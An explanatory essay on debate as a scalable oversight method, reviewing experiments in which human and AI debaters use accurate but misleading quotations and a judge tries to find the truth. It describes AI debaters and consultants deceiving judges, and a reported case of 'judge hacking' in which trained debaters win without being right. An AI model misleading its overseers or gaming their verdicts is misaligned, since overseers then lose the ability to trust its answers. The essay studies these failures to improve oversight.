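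The remaining kind, distracting evidence, is the closest to cherry-picking. Suppose a report on a structurally sound bridge contains the sentence "Bolts from batch 12 failed the strength test", and twenty separate entries elsewhere record the replacement of those bolts. The sentence is true and alarming, and the honest debater needs all twenty entries to show that the problem was fixed. In the formal version, k equally unlikely fixes cancel an unlikely problem. Revealing the problem takes one turn and drives the judge's expectation to 0, while the honest debater needs k rounds to reverse the effect. The dishonest debater only needs to keep revealing such problems until the judge runs out of patience.

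Kovařík and Carey also suggest a way to detect such failures. Going second can help a debater and never hurts, and the debate's error is at least half the difference that the speaking order can make to the judge's final belief. If reversing the order changes the result substantially, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. But a debate can give the same result in either order and still be wrong.

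When pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so each debater does best by revealing its strongest pieces, and the speaking order makes no difference. Suppose one side has three pieces that each multiply the odds in its favour by 7.4, and the other has thirty that each multiply them by 1.65. All the evidence together favours the side with thirty pieces by about 8,000 to 1. But after three rounds, the judge favours the side with three pieces by 90 to 1, and the side with thirty doesn't take the lead until the twelfth round. If the debate ends before then, even a debater free to choose its answer would do best to argue for the wrong one.

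In principle, the judge can estimate how much is missing. If debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, no unseen piece can be stronger than the last one its side has shown. But in this example 27 pieces remain unseen after three rounds, and the judge doesn't know which side they favour, so the estimate allows for almost any answer.

The prospects are much better when a few features matter far more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, as when someone gives the city a person lives in but not the address. They assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. After N rounds the error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the error is at most an eighth after nine rounds and about 3 percent after 25, even though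 neither debater has revealed everything. A report with a good summary might resemble this case, but a report whose meaning is spread evenly over forty entries would not.

Like Glazer and Rubinstein, Kovařík and Carey assume that correcting evidence exists and that both debaters can find it. They test whether it fits into the debate, and what happens when a judge weighs each fragment correctly but ignores how the debaters selected it. Their negative results also depend on debaters being unable to make general claims. In the unfair debate about eleven conditions, if an honest debater could say "all eleven hold", the opponent would need to reveal just one that didn't to refute that claim. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, and holding debaters to them, seem critical for the success of debate.

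They mention another remedy for selective evidence, a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. In a debate over a document, the debaters would argue about whether a quotation is cherry-picked. They warn that the second debate may be harder to judge than the original question.

### True pixels chosen to deceive

Irving and colleagues' experiment, which inspired feature debates, tested some of this with a real classifier and images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The researchers trained the judge to recognise a digit from four or six randomly selected white pixels, so it had no training on pixels selected to mislead it. The debaters were untrained. Before each move, they used a search program to play out 10,000 possible continuations and see how the judge would respond.

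| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did better than with random pixels, even though half the pixels it saw came from a player trying to deceive it. The improvement was much larger when the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. Otherwise, the liar can start with pixels that fit several wrong digits and choose one after seeing how the honest player responds. Irving and colleagues connect this with their reason for expecting short debates to work, which is that stating an argument in advance leaves the opponent fewer alternatives to answer.

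Speaking order also mattered less when the liar had to commit. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0 percent of games when it went first and 68.4 percent when it went second. With a commitment, the figures were 83.8 and 86.7 percent. This is a desirable result by Kovařík and Carey's test.

The rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent slightly overstates how much debate helps. Once the liar has committed to a digit, the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, and some of the improvement may come from having any informed player select the pixels, rather than from one player answering the other. But the researchers also gave the liar a large advantage. They played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded.

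In the experiment, the honest player knows the whole image, gets an equal share of the pixels and can rehearse almost without limit. The experiment tests whether a judge unprepared for selective evidence can still reach the right answer, and whether a liar benefits from being able to change its story. A debater assigned an answer about a document is committed to that answer, just as the liar who names a digit is committed to the digit, but it isn't committed to what any particular quotation means.

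The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of the rule that players could reveal only white pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rule didn't allow it. Quotation has a similar limit, because no excerpt can show that the rest of a document doesn't mention some point. Unlike the players in the digit game, a debater using language can say that the point is missing and challenge the opponent to quote a passage that mentions it.

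## What happened in experiments where the judge saw only quotations?

The judge in the digit game was an image classifier. To learn whether people can use one debater's quotations to correct another's, researchers ran debates about long stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The results were discouraging in 2022 and much better by 2024. These researchers mainly measured how often the judge picked the correct answer. It is harder to find out what happened to individual misleading quotations, and some of the best evidence is a handful of published transcripts.

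### Two early studies that found no benefit

In their one-turn study from April 2022, Parrish and colleagues paid 14 writers to defend right and wrong answers. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because those are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. Sometimes the judges saw only the story, sometimes the story and the writers' excerpts, and sometimes the arguments as well.

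The excerpts made judges more accurate. Judges were right 63 to 70 percent of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer, and 72 to 74 percent of the time with excerpts. Adding arguments brought no further gain, with accuracy at 68 to 72 percent. Each additional excerpt for an answer also raised the share of judges choosing it, by 2.8 percentage points without arguments and 4.2 points with them. A debater could presumably exploit this by piling up accurate quotations that prove little.

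Writers in this study could not reply to each other, so a misleading excerpt went unanswered unless the other writer happened to have picked text that corrected it, or the judge clicked through to the story and noticed the problem. In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals, to which writers could attach more excerpts, and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges who read the arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2 percent afterwards. Judges who had only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8 percent of the time. The differences were not statistically significant.

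Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. In a sample the researchers reviewed, 90 percent of the rebuttals for the correct answer clearly responded to the opposing argument. The researchers also noticed that writers defending a plainly false answer sometimes took facts out of context or lied, so the rebuttals had something to correct. But writers didn't have to support a rebuttal with new text, and the judges had access to the story. Michael and colleagues later suggested that such judges may have learned as much from skimming the story as from the debaters. They also pointed out that a writer who knows the exchange will end after one rebuttal has less reason to avoid claims that further questioning would discredit.

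### Debates over a story the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues changed both conditions in 2023. They hid the story from the judge, who could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. The 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn.

The questions were deliberately hard. Most people who had seen the story for only 45 seconds got them wrong, while everyone who had read it without a time limit got them right. The researchers also kept only questions that the untimed readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, so that a debater couldn't win with a single quotation.

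Judges picked the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or faulty, the researchers estimated that even a judge who had read the story would have answered only about 92.5 percent correctly. Judges did better in debates despite seeing less of the story, 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent in consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.0.

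The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February but didn't develop consultancy until June, and some participants had changed by then. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). More reassuringly, a later experiment with different debaters and judges found a gap of the same size.

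When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of AI debates and 80 percent of AI consultancies. Two AI debaters together showed the judge only 127 new characters per round out of a possible 500, and 35 percent of what they quoted was text they had already quoted. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at deceiving judges. AI consultants defending the wrong answer deceived them 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael argues for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough for it to matter, but cautions that the human result comes from a single domain.

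### The 24 debates that went wrong

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One case could have several labels, and these were the main ones:

| Problem | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
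| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| The honest side didn't respond to the other debater | 21% (5) | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| The question itself was faulty | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |

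These figures are rough because there were so few debates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 46 percent figure runs from about 28 to 65 percent, so the order of the first few rows could be due to chance.

The contrast with consultancy is clearer. In about half of the failed consultancies, the story contained evidence that would have settled the question, but the judge never saw it. Adding an opponent mostly removes that problem, though the opponent doesn't always choose the right evidence and the judge doesn't always take it in. Michael and colleagues are optimistic about debate because a more skilled honest debater should make fewer mistakes, while a more skilled consultant should hide evidence even better. They concede that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

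The table gives little information about two of the obstacles to correction. The closest example of a case where no correcting text exists is one debate in which the correct answer required large inferences beyond the text. The researchers had no label for an honest debater who ran out of room to quote, so the table doesn't show how often the quotation budget was to blame.

One transcript shows the danger of ending a debate early. The question was whether a character called Robert, created to be perfectly logical, still had feelings about killing a man. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic who does not comprehend love or hate. The debaters wrote these opening statements simultaneously. The judge then ended the debate, 70 percent confident in the wrong answer, before the honest debater could respond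 to Robert's description of himself.

### Misleading quotations in the transcripts

Michael and colleagues also printed complete transcripts, some chosen because they were interesting and others drawn at random. In five of them, readers can follow a misleading quotation from its first appearance to the verdict.

The first example comes from *The Cool War*, a story about a Soviet spy named Pashkov who sells weapons to two Cubans. The question was why he sells them. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater had a strong quotation for the wrong answer, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is accurate, but Pashkov is lying to the Cubans when he says it.

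The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans, who complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge overlooked part of this evidence, was at first 70 percent confident in the wrong answer, and asked for proof that the Russian was Pashkov. The honest debater supplied Pashkov's description of himself as short and fat, and then the passage in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge had also kept asking the dishonest debater for more of the conversation about the weapons, and the part the dishonest debater finally quoted included Pashkov slipping that same invoice into his pocket. The judge ended 99 percent confident in the correct answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested it.

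The passages about the stolen car and the arrests come roughly 1,700 to 3,900 words after the misleading quotation. That is much too far away to count as local context, but a few short excerpts were enough.

Another judge heard the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the same quotation. The judge did nearly everything a careful judge could, even asking which evidence a dishonest debater would use to defend the other answer. The consultant admitted that the police had arrested the Cubans but left out their complaint about being framed. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help, and ended at 60 percent for the wrong answer while suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something. The consultant had even mentioned the invoice in Pashkov's pocket, but the judge didn't see why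 it mattered because nobody connected it to the stolen car.

Michael and colleagues selected this pair because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it shows how correction can work but not how often it does. A debate about *Stalemate in Space* turned out worse. The question was whether a telepath named Perat manipulated a woman named Evelyn by reading her true thoughts, or trusted her because she had fooled him. The second answer is correct. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence in which Perat never takes his probe from her mind, and another in which she feels a strong probe in her brain.

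The honest debater replied that both quotations were out of context and quoted what follows each one. Just after the first, the story mentions that the probe was not too difficult to elude. After the second, it lists the false memories that Evelyn was feeding to the probe. The argument for debate relies on this kind of correction, and here it moved the judge from 65 percent for the wrong answer to 75 percent for the right one.

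The debaters then argued about who had shot Evelyn's father. Evelyn had, but the honest debater claimed that another woman did it. The dishonest debater produced quotations that placed only Perat and Evelyn at the scene. The judge finished 99 percent confident in the wrong answer, even though the honest debater had exposed both misleading quotations and the judge had remarked that the dishonest debater never answered the point about eluding the probe.

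In *Jupiter's Joke*, one of five human debates that the researchers drew at random, the dishonest debater argued that the queen of some scorpion-like aliens hated humans, and quoted her reaction to a visitor, "An earthman?" The honest debater added her next words, "Like Pard Hoskins?", and argued that she was angry about a particular criminal. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65 to 50 percent, but the judge didn't comment on the completed quotation. The dishonest debater then produced other evidence of the queen's temper. The judge chose the wrong answer mainly because the honest debater had earlier misremembered which planet some emeralds were on, which the judge took for a lie.

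In a consultancy about *Muck Man*, the judge had to find the missing context alone. In the story, doctors alter convicts' bodies for work on other planets, and the judge had to decide what the main benefit of becoming such a "changeling" was. The consultant defended a wrong answer, superhuman powers, by quoting a phrase about the greater advantages of changeling bodies. The consultant left out the next sentence, in which, unfortunately for the companies involved, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".

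The judge didn't see those seven words until the consultant's eighth turn. In the seventh, the consultant had quoted the beginning of the sentence and then part of the next sentence, skipping the part that mattered. The judge noticed the gap in the position numbers and demanded the rest. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65 percent to 40 percent and then to 10 percent. An opponent with access to the story could have quoted the whole sentence in the second round. In feedback sessions, participants recommended that judges in a consultancy ask for more text around particular quotations, by position number, and even for random parts of the story.

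### Selecting debaters for persuasiveness

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues got the result with AI debaters that Michael and colleagues had failed to get. They used GPT-4-Turbo and had it write 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which hadn't read the story, then selected the version that a judge was likely to find most persuasive. These were the verdicts:

| Judge | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has read the story |
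|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The last figure for people is an estimate from earlier work on the same collection of stories. If the estimate is about right, people who saw only 900 words of argument and quotation did nearly as well as people who had read everything.

Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Both sides improved, but the honest side improved more. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants improved. The model that selected the arguments couldn't have been favouring the truth, since it had no access to the story. Khan and colleagues call the debate result weak evidence that debate would produce truthful answers if both sides argued as well as possible.

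In the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common problem was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. Michael and colleagues had found much the same with human debaters. So in both studies, the honest side often lost because it didn't find or use the best passage, which is more hopeful than if no such passage had existed. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4-Turbo and may now choose quotations better, but dishonest debaters may also have become better at finding passages that mislead.

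Khan and colleagues also found that judges did no better when they could ask questions during the debate. Questions were essential in the *Muck Man* consultancy, where nobody else would ask for the missing words, but they are apparently less necessary when the debater has an opponent.

Judges in these debates also had a fair idea of when they were right. Human judges were at least 75 percent confident in their verdicts on 65 percent of the questions, and they answered 94 percent of those questions correctly.

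All the debaters were models already trained to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with models inclined to deceive. A debater that merely follows an instruction to defend a wrong answer may not search very hard for the most misleading passage in a story.

### Training debaters to win

In September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model through self-play to win debates about stories the judge could not see, rather than just selecting the best of 16 arguments from an unchanged model. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

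The single-turn experiments matter most for the question of context. In a one-turn debate, both sides write at the same time without seeing each other's argument, so neither can respond to a misleading quotation. If debate's advantage came from replies, judges should have been less accurate than with two turns, but they were equally accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues compared these debates with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer. To the judge, this is identical to a one-turn debate, since both consist of two independent arguments. Before the models were trained, judges were equally accurate in both formats. After training, judges were more accurate with the models trained to debate. The researchers conclude that training models to win debates encourages behaviour that helps a judge find the correct answer.

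It isn't clear what that behaviour is. The models may have learned to avoid quotations that an opposing argument would make look foolish, or the honest ones may have learned to quote the decisive passage before anyone asked for it. Either would be good news, but neither involves an honest debater correcting a quotation after seeing it. Part of debate's benefit evidently arises before anyone replies, and verdicts can improve even when correction is impossible.

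In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy extends beyond tasks where the judge can't see the text. They used weaker language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, this time with an evolutionary search for debate strategies, and measured success by win rates and by how often the judge picked the correct answer.

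Several of the 2026 experiments concern problems the judge can read in full. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improves on consultancy in coding, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. An earlier version of the paper reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the later rebuttals changed almost nothing. If that holds for documents too, one good correction would achieve most of what a long exchange could.

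They also recommend checking whether the judge tries to verify a criticism or simply believes it. A judge who has the code can verify it. With only quotations, the judge can check that the words are in the document and how they fit with the other quotations, but has to trust much of the rest. Results for problems the judge can see may therefore be too optimistic for problems hidden from the judge. People and models may also respond differently to a debate, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

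Other researchers have started to use a judge's verdict as the reward in training. This risks reward hacking, where a model learns to score highly without doing the task properly. *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy*, a post from July 2026, describes the hope that a strong opponent will make a judge harder to exploit than a fixed grading system. The post reports that answers improved, but that judge hacking also occurred, with debaters finding ways to win that had little to do with being right.

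*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more favourable result in mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. One debater, Alice, proposes a solution; another, Bob, criticises it; and a model judges whether Alice is right. The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution.

The instructions for that comparison require the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, a rule that resembles quotation checking. Nobody in the experiment can look anything up, so without the rule Alice could support a wrong solution with a theorem that doesn't exist. In a debate about a document, software can confirm that a quotation is real, so debaters can use evidence that this judge would have to reject. But a real quotation can still be misleading,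 and we can't learn much about that problem from an experiment with these rules.

### Is the hidden story an artificial test?

One objection to the story experiments is that hiding the text creates an artificial gap between judge and debaters. The judges lacked only information they would have understood, and they could have answered most of the questions by reading for half an hour. When an AI system knows more than its supervisor about protein chemistry, for example, showing the supervisor another paragraph may not help.

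Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Michael and colleagues describe their experiment as testing a limited notion of expertise. The objection is weaker for the narrower question of cherry-picked quotations. Someone who asks an AI system about a 900-page report is in much the same position as these judges, because the report is too long to read. The experiments are artificial because the stories are short and the questions about them have settled answers. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for questions that require much more evidence, such as the published research on a scientific topic.

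*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a different concern, that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, and what persuades a judge may not be true. The experiments of Khan and colleagues suggest that, for GPT-4-Turbo and these stories, what was persuasive also tended to be true. It is less certain that this would hold under much heavier training, given the reports of judge hacking.

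### Verdicts do not measure exposure

The 84 percent accuracy measures how often judges reached the correct verdict, not how often honest debaters exposed misleading quotations. In the debate on *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater exposed two misleading quotations, but the verdict was still wrong. The reverse also happens. In an AI debate that Michael and colleagues drew at random, the question was whether a factory was more like ordinary automation with one human operator or more like an artificial intelligence. The dishonest debater quoted the owner's remark that control of the operation was slipping from his grasp as evidence that he was merely overseeing the machines. The remark seems to fit the other answer better, but the honest debater never mentioned it. The judge still reached the correct verdict, complaining that the dishonest debater had offered no evidence.

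A simple calculation shows how loosely the two numbers are connected. Suppose every debate contains one misleading quotation. Let e be the share of these that the honest debater exposes, r the chance of a correct verdict after exposure, and u the chance of a correct verdict without it. The judge's accuracy is then:

accuracy = e × r + (1 − e) × u

Consultancy gives a rough estimate of u, the judge's accuracy when a misleading quotation isn't exposed, because there is no opponent to expose it. Judges facing dishonest human consultants were right 60 percent of the time. If u is 0.6 and exposure always leads to a correct verdict, an accuracy of 84 percent implies that honest debaters exposed 60 percent of the misleading quotations. If exposure leads to a correct verdict only 90 percent of the time, the same accuracy implies that they exposed 80 percent.

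Even the value of u is doubtful. A judge in a consultancy knows that nobody is checking the consultant, so has reason to be suspicious. In a debate, an opponent's failure to object makes a claim more believable, so a misleading quotation that the honest debater doesn't challenge might sway the judge more than it would in a consultancy. If u were 0.4 and exposure always worked, the implied exposure rate would be 73 percent. Real debates also contain several quotations, many of them fair, and the published accuracy figures don't separate these from the misleading ones.

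To measure exposure directly, researchers would first have to identify the misleading quotations, ideally with help from readers who know the whole document. They would then record whether the opponent quoted text that corrects each one, and whether the judge stopped believing what the quotation had suggested. Michael and colleagues have collected much of the data this requires. Their judges stated a probability after every round, their transcripts give the position of each quotation in the story, and they have released the debates as a dataset. Someone would still have to read the stories and decide which quotations were misleading.

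## Does it cost more to correct a quotation than to make it?

To correct a cherry-picked quotation, the honest debater has to find the correcting text, show it to the judge and explain why it matters. Finding the text takes computation, showing it uses up the quotation budget, and explaining it uses up the rest of the debater's turn. The dishonest debater needs the same kinds of resources to mislead the judge. Since the two sides usually have equal abilities and equal limits, the honest debater is at a disadvantage if correcting a quotation takes much more of these resources than choosing one.

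### Finding, showing and explaining

The honest debater often has the easier search. It knows where the quotation came from and can start with the sentences around it. The dishonest debater has to look through the document for a passage that seems to support a false answer, and there may not be a good one. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the researchers held back each speech until both debaters had finished. Otherwise the judge could have used the delay to work out who was lying. Misleading someone with a real text was evidently hard work, though the researchers didn't time the search for quotations separately.

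The length of a correction depends on what the dishonest debater left out. "The bridge is safe for traffic" is 30 characters long and the missing words, "provided lorries stay off it", are 28, so the correction is slightly shorter. In the August load test example, the correction was three times as long as the quotation. For "Span 7 shows no rust", quoting the entries for all 39 rusting spans would take nearly a hundred times as many characters.

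A misleading quotation usually needs little explanation, because the debater chose one whose meaning seems obvious. Correcting it can take much more. To follow the correction in the debate about *The Cool War*, the judge had to connect an invoice, a stolen car and a short, fat Russian. In an average round, the human debaters in that experiment used 88 percent of their character limit but only 72 percent of their quotation allowance, so they came closer to running out of room to argue than to quote.

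Explaining is harder still when the judge doesn't know the subject. Barnes and colleagues found that debaters working on physics problems struggled to refer precisely to a concept in 250 characters. Their rules let a debater label a piece of text and refer to it by number afterwards, which saves a little space.

### Brandolini's law and the Gish gallop

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, hadn't measured anything when he came up with Brandolini's law, the popular idea that refuting a false claim always takes more work than making it. He thought of it in 2013 after watching a journalist argue with a former prime minister on a television talk show. The University of Sydney's *bulldust assymetry factor in fake news* (2022) quotes an early version, in which refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it, but the figure of ten was part of a joke.

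First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* describes two projects that measured how long corrections take to appear. In one, Twitter users typically settled a true rumour within two hours but took about 14 hours to debunk a false one. In the other, fact-checking articles appeared about 13 hours after the misinformation they checked.

These figures measure delay, not effort. A fact-checker who publishes 13 hours after a rumour starts may have been unaware of it for most of that time. In a debate, the opponent sees every quotation and has a reason to object to it. A lie on social media can reach people who never see the correction, whereas the judge of a debate hears both sides. Brandolini was thinking of people who can make things up, while a debater whose quotations are verified has to find real passages to quote.

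The better comparison is with speakers who make too many points to answer, even if each one is easy to refute. Duane Gish, an American creationist, raised so many weak arguments in debates that no opponent could answer them all in time. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop in 1994. Competitive debaters in American schools and colleges use a similar tactic called spreading, in which they talk extremely fast because judges tend to penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered.

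### Five fragments in one turn

Suppose each debater may quote 250 characters per turn, the limit that Michael and colleagues used. In each turn, the dishonest debater quotes five accurate but misleading fragments of 50 characters. Each fragment needs 150 characters of context to correct, about the same proportion as in the load test example. Correcting the first five takes the honest debater 750 characters, or three turns. By then the dishonest debater has quoted fifteen fragments, ten of which are still uncorrected.

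More generally, if each fragment is *f* characters long and takes *c* characters to correct, a debater with the same character limit can correct at most a fraction *f*/*c* of them. That fraction is a third here, and would be a tenth if Brandolini's figure applied to characters. Raising the limit for both sides doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can then quote more fragments.

Long corrections also take up the judge's time. Michael and colleagues scored a judge as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge who is 70 percent sure of an answer should continue for three more rounds only if they are likely to leave the judge about 80 percent sure of one answer or the other. On average, a round of human debate improved the judge's score by 0.09 before the deduction. A typical round therefore gained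 more than the 0.05 it lost, but a round spent on one minor fragment might not.

The honest debater can save quotation budget by describing the context instead of quoting it. "True only in August; in January the deck moved 40 mm" takes about 50 characters of argument. A debater with 500 characters left for argument could describe the context of all five fragments in one turn. This removes most of the disadvantage, provided the judge believes a description that the opponent doesn't dispute. If the judge accepts only quotations, the disadvantage remains.

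### Why one exposed fragment might be enough

Irving and colleagues have a more radical answer to the gallop. Under their rule, the honest debater only has to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. The debater can therefore pick one fragment, use 150 characters to give its context, and ignore the other four.

Their case for short debates depends on this rule. A full argument about a hard question branches into far more points and counterpoints than a judge could read, and debate is supposed to follow only the most contested branch. A debater who abandons that branch for another loses. In the holiday debate, for example, the debater who began with Alaska can't switch to Hawaii when Bali turns out to be better. Likewise, a dishonest debater whose first fragment fails can't switch to the other four.

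Under this rule, quoting more fragments is risky for a dishonest debater. If the honest debater has a 50 percent chance of exposing each fragment, independently of the others, it has a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one of five. The dishonest debater would do better to quote only its best fragment, which leaves the honest debater just one to correct.

The rule depends on judges being willing to apply it, and Irving and colleagues recognise that they may find it unnatural. They imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one, and may need explicit instructions not to. The temptation isn't entirely irrational, because an honest debater short of space will correct whichever fragment is easiest to correct, and this may be the one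 that mattered least.

The dishonest debater can encourage this. A reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues predicted that a debater about to lose a point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant. The honest debater would then have to explain why it mattered, which would use up some of the space the rule had saved.

Verified quotations raise a further difficulty, because each fragment is genuine and the fault lies in the argument the debater has built from them. Barnes and colleagues' rules let a debater object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to individual claims, but that objection is harder to explain than a missing clause.

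The rule also works badly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, as Irving and colleagues concede. Suppose five independent fragments each favour the wrong answer by only three to two. Together they favour it by about 7.6 to 1, so a judge who began undecided becomes 88 percent sure of the wrong answer. If the honest debater shows that one fragment is worthless, the judge is still more than 83 percent sure. It would be unreasonable to reject the whole argument because of one bad fragment, and an honest debater might well need to make the same kind of argument.

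Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. This protects honest debaters who rely on modest evidence, but also a dishonest debater who leaves out twenty fragments that point the other way and gives a modest, accurate weight to each of the five that remain. Irving and colleagues say that debates of this kind need testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

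Michael and colleagues let their judges decide how to punish exposed lies, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and it wasn't always clear whether a debater had lied. In two of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater. At least once, an honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help. In the *Jupiter's Joke* debate, the judge did roughly what a strict rule for punishing falsehoods would require, and the honest debater lost over a mistake about some emeralds.

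So the rule helps only if dishonest debaters get caught much more often than honest ones make mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect the rule to become more useful as debaters improve. This is plausible for AI debaters because they can check every statement against the document before making it, while human debaters had to rely partly on memory.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

The calculations so far assume that the honest debater knows what is wrong with the other side's case. Honest debaters in the story experiments sometimes overlooked the evidence they needed, but those stories were short enough to reread. In some arguments, finding the flaw can take far more work than creating it.

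The problem first appeared in recursive debate, where the debaters narrow the dispute in each round until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. One debater states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then divide that half in the same way. They can narrow a million numbers to one in about 20 rounds, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This works only if the opponent can tell in every round which half contains the mistake.

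In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to prevent this, which they called an obfuscated argument. It works as follows:

1. The dishonest debater divides a false conclusion into two claims that would together prove it, choosing them so that neither debater can tell which one is false.
2. The honest debater knows that there must be a mistake, but has to guess which claim to challenge.
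3. If it challenges the true claim, the dishonest debater can defend that claim honestly and win.
4. If it challenges the false claim, the dishonest debater divides it again in the same way.

If there is only one flaw, the honest debater's chance of still being on track to find it halves every round. After ten rounds, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater argues that it has none by dividing the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges and claiming that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to find which range contains the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for numbers of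 that size.

The same thing happened in arguments about everyday physics. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes argued both sides. She was confident the water would travel equally far from each pipe, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that the water would travel further from one of them. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake in it.

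Telling judges to distrust long, complicated arguments doesn't help, because honest arguments can be long and complicated too. A dishonest debater can also insist that a sound proof must have a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust such an argument only if it was short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a single flaw wouldn't overturn it.

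Length alone doesn't cause this problem. A 900-page report might contain 20,000 sentences, and a debater can read them all to find one that contradicts a quotation. The search is much harder if the contradiction appears only when several sentences are read together. Those 20,000 sentences form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion groups of three. A good debater wouldn't try them all, but it could easily miss the group that matters.

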